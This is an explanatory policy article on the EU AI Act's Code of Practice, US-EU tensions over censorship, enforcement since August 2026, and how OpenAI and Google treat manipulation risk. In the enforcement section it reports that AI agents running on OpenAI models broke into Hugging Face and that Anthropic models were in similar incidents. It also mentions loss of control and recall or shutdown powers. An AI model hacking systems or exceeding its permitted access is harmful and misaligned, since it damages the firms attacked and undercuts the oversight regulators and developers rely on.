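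According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The drafters described manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and said it could undermine democratic processes. An AI campaign that covertly talked millions of people out of voting would be a clear example, but a chatbot that gave one wrong polling date probably would not, because the chapter covers harm that only highly capable models make possible.

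A signatory has to work out how each risk could lead to harm, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment before release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it closely resembles one the company has already assessed as safe, or the company looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

Two smaller requirements matter for the dispute. A signatory has to describe whether and how governments influence its decisions to develop or release a model, and it has to record how and why it changes its safety framework. If it dropped a risk from the framework because of pressure from Washington, it would have to give a reason to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it could give a more flattering reason than the real one.

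Euronews reported that about 26 companies signed at first. The list had 28 names in April 2026, and by September the European Commission listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the eight companies that disappeared from the list is a leading lab. Despite a year of threats from Washington, no large American signatory appears to have withdrawn.

Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, creates legal uncertainty and goes further than the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and objected that the rest, especially the copyright rules, harms innovation. Both companies must still show in some other way that they meet the legal duties covered by the parts they did not sign.

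Neither company's main complaint was about censorship, although both have made that complaint about other rules. xAI even accepted the one chapter that names harmful manipulation. It signed four months before the Commission fined X, so it might decide differently today, but it was still listed as a signatory in September 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission can now demand information, access models to test them, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is half the DSA's. The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical talks, which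 it had already been holding with the companies for a year.

President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, then announced his trade investigation nine days before the Commission's new AI Act enforcement powers took effect. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" anyway.

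The AI Office used these powers within a month. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

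The Commission then focused on hacking. In July, AI agents running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models were involved in similar incidents. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. Recall is the Act's harshest remedy, and the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

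In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches in such cases. The US Justice Department has made a similar complaint about jurisdiction over X, so Washington could easily take up the argument, though it would then be defending companies whose models had attacked an American firm.

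As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models or announced a request about manipulation, although its July statement on enforcement listed manipulation among the risks that companies must address (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). It may be avoiding the subject most likely to provoke Washington, but it may also have focused elsewhere because the attacks were urgent and the AI Office is small. Soares reports that the office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that had urged the Commission to act, suggested starting with cyber risks.

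### Four ways the dispute could spread

American officials could start treating a model's refusals and filters as censorship. The best evidence is a draft contract clause that banned refusals, which the General Services Administration has since rewritten. Read literally, the ban would also have covered most labs' rules against helping with malware or weapons, because those rules are the labs' own discretionary policies.

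Complaints about censorship have mostly concerned bias, discrimination and political content, and no lab appears to have dropped a filter for cyberattacks or biological weapons because of them. American politicians have also asked for more control over dangerous capabilities. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed that developers build in a way to suspend or shut down their models when they face severe risks.

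Labs could also avoid EU codes because they fear American penalties. The Trump administration criticised the Code when the Commission confirmed it in August 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). The Federal Trade Commission's letter on foreign laws gives companies a general reason to worry, and federal agencies may ask AI vendors to disclose changes they made because of another government's rules. But the letter was about Americans' speech, privacy and security, and testing whether a model would help someone make bioweapons doesn't reduce any of these. Labs also have a reason to sign the Code, since signatories expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines in Europe. In May 2026 OpenAI advertised a safety document as its way of following the Code, which a company afraid of punishment at home would probably have done more quietly.

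Losing outside researchers would harm some fields more than others. The State Department's instruction to consular staff covers applicants who have worked in content moderation, fact-checking or online safety. Someone who studies how AI manipulates voters may well have held such a job, which is unlikely for someone who tests whether a model can help build a virus. The five people barred in December 2025 work in campaigning or regulation, not AI testing. The State Department does not appear to have refused anyone a visa for evaluating AI, though it rarely explains individual refusals.

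The EU could trade away parts of the AI Act for lower tariffs. In November 2025, three months after the joint trade statement, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU adopted the change in July 2026. Most of the rules now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include those on systems meant to influence voters, so the delay could be a concession on elections.

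A more ordinary explanation for the delay is that the technical standards companies need to comply were late, and the original proposal tied the delay to their completion. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In other respects, the 2026 amendments made the law stricter. From 2 December, they ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)).

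The amendments also put the Commission in sole charge of AI systems built into services designated under the DSA, and of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. It can impose daily penalties on them, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Its direct control over AI features at Google and Meta is hard to explain if the EU was giving way to Washington on AI.

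The change makes it easier for the dispute to spread, because the European Commission, which American officials accuse of censoring elections, is now also the main AI regulator for chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT. The Commission's draft procedures for AI cases would let companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. Companies would then have fewer Commission documents to hand over to Congress, whether or not the Commission intended this.

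### Persuasion in OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks

Leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model acquires them. Persuasion was one of the capabilities tracked in OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, and the top threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. By early 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

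In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, the company limited its tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A category now had to meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
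- The harm is new, in the sense that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did "not fit the criteria" but did not say which ones. Measurement cannot have been the problem, since OpenAI had been scoring its models on persuasion, and later experiments have measured it well. Persuasion more likely failed on severity and speed, because a model that shifted voters by a few points could change a government without killing anyone, and opinions change gradually. OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need solutions from society as a whole. It moved persuasion to its rules on model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations.

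The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to AI persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI, given how extreme its old threshold was. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its usage rules, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. OpenAI has since loosened one of those rules, its ban on political campaigning, at least in its public election statement.

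Without internal records, an outsider can't tell whether political pressure led OpenAI to make the change. It came three months after Trump took office, and a month after Jim Jordan asked AI companies about alleged censorship pressure from the Biden administration. But OpenAI rewrote much of the framework at the same time, and some of the other revisions, such as downgrading nuclear weapons to a research topic, have no apparent link to complaints about censorship. The company could also have had a commercial motive, because the old framework did not allow it to release a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, and persuasion scores were rising.

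Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It defined this as the misuse of models with powerful manipulative abilities to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Jordan had sent Google's parent company, Alphabet, the same request for documents that he sent OpenAI, so American pressure alone cannot explain why OpenAI dropped the subject and Google took it up.

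Google DeepMind (2026) described in March how it measures manipulation. Researchers record people's views on a subject, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a model with no explicit instruction to manipulate, or a model told to manipulate. Afterwards they measure what people believe and how they behave. They record both how well the manipulation works and how often the model attempts it, because a persuasive model is less worrying if it never attempts manipulation than if it does so unprompted.

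| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion (April) | Added harmful manipulation (September) |
| Stated reason | It does not meet the criteria for severe harm, and many of the risks need solutions from society | Models could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Position in 2026 | Covers harmful manipulation in a separate framework for legal duties (May) | Keeps the category (April), with a danger threshold it calls "exploratory" |

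Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) introduced a lower warning level for some risks, including biological weapons and AI research, but not for manipulation. Cyberattacks did not get one either, so the omission is not evidence that Google became more lenient on manipulation because it is politically sensitive. The independent newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the update an improvement but objected that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement and has little accountability to outsiders.

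On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. It serves as the company's public summary for the EU's Code and as its framework under a Californian law on catastrophic risks. It covers exactly the four risks that the Code specifies: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This match makes it very likely that OpenAI brought manipulation back because of the Code.

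The return has limits. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and described the new document as applying parts of it to particular legal duties. So OpenAI assesses manipulation because a regulator expects it to. If the EU weakened the Code, the company would have much less reason to keep assessing manipulation than to keep tracking biological weapons, which it does by choice.

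### Commitments that grew during the dispute

OpenAI and Google kept or strengthened their rules on the most dangerous AI capabilities during the dispute. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must install safeguards before releasing a model with "high" capability in biology or hacking. If a model reaches "critical" capability, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google's new warning levels trigger precautions earlier, and the company raised its security standard.

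Outside scrutiny also increased. On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto publication. In mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

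These agreements are good evidence that the dispute has not scared labs away from outside testers, but the labs might have gone further without it. The agreements also followed a summer of embarrassing attacks by the two companies' own models and came soon after the AI Office's first requests, either of which would have given the labs a strong reason to act. The agreements may do little for research on voters, because METR and Apollo are best known for testing whether models can act on their own or deceive their developers.

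Competition arguably threatens these commitments more directly than the dispute over election rules does. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and remain more protective than the rival. Google also considers what other public models can already do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

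### Where speech and dangerous capabilities overlap

The dispute seems more likely to affect safeguards that could restrict one party's lawful opinions more than another's. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen cannot do this in any obvious way, and neither can a rule that keeps an agent out of other people's computers. That probably explains why American officials who attack the DSA have mostly left such safeguards alone. Commitments on manipulation, marking AI content and access to data seem more exposed.

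Manipulation is the hardest case because the Code treats it as a dangerous capability, but a model manipulates people entirely through speech. In the persuasion experiments, models won people over mainly by giving them many facts. A lab that wanted a less persuasive model might have to make it give fewer facts or argue less willingly, and the side that lost the better advocate would call this censorship. A small open model also learned to persuade about as well as a much larger one, which weakens the idea that only the most advanced models pose this risk.

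Safeguards against hidden persuasion are easier to defend in both the EU and the US. The Code's drafters were especially concerned about influence that people do not notice, and Trump's order on federal AI purchases bars developers from building in partisan judgements that users neither asked for nor can readily see. Testing whether a chatbot nudges users towards a party without being asked would serve both aims. Conflict is more likely if the AI Office asks an American lab how it limits open political argument, particularly shortly before the French election.

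One of the two kinds of marks on AI content, which includes watermarks and other machine-readable marks, records how a file was made and contains no judgement of what it shows. These marks have support in both Republican and Democratic states, and OpenAI has backed state bills on the subject in Florida and California. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on AI transparency, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI is one of them. Systems that were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

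Visible labels are closer to speech, as the Californian ruling on parody videos showed. The EU's rules are lighter for deepfakes that are evidently satire, but Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, quoted by Soares, points out that the joke may stop being obvious once someone reposts the video elsewhere. Someone then has to judge whether viewers would still get the joke, which is a judgement about content. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank Interface says that a label does not show whether the content is accurate or manipulative, and that AI messages can persuade people who know that AI produced them. Labels therefore risk accusations of censorship for a fairly modest benefit.

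Researchers' access to platform data has become part of the dispute, even though it doesn't require removing any posts, because the US government is supporting Musk and X against a fine that was partly for obstructing researchers. The Code covers a different kind of access, under which evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards, technical information about it, and enough time, typically at least 20 working days. This may be most of what they need to assess biological weapons or hacking risks, because they can test the model directly.

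Researchers who test models for manipulation also need to know what happens when ordinary people talk to the models. They can recruit volunteers, as Google DeepMind did, or build their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did, but neither method would reveal a real campaign using a commercial chatbot on voters, because only the company has those conversations. In the EU, researchers will be able to apply for such data from ChatGPT once its DSA duties begin. For Claude or the separate Gemini app, they still need the companies to share it voluntarily.
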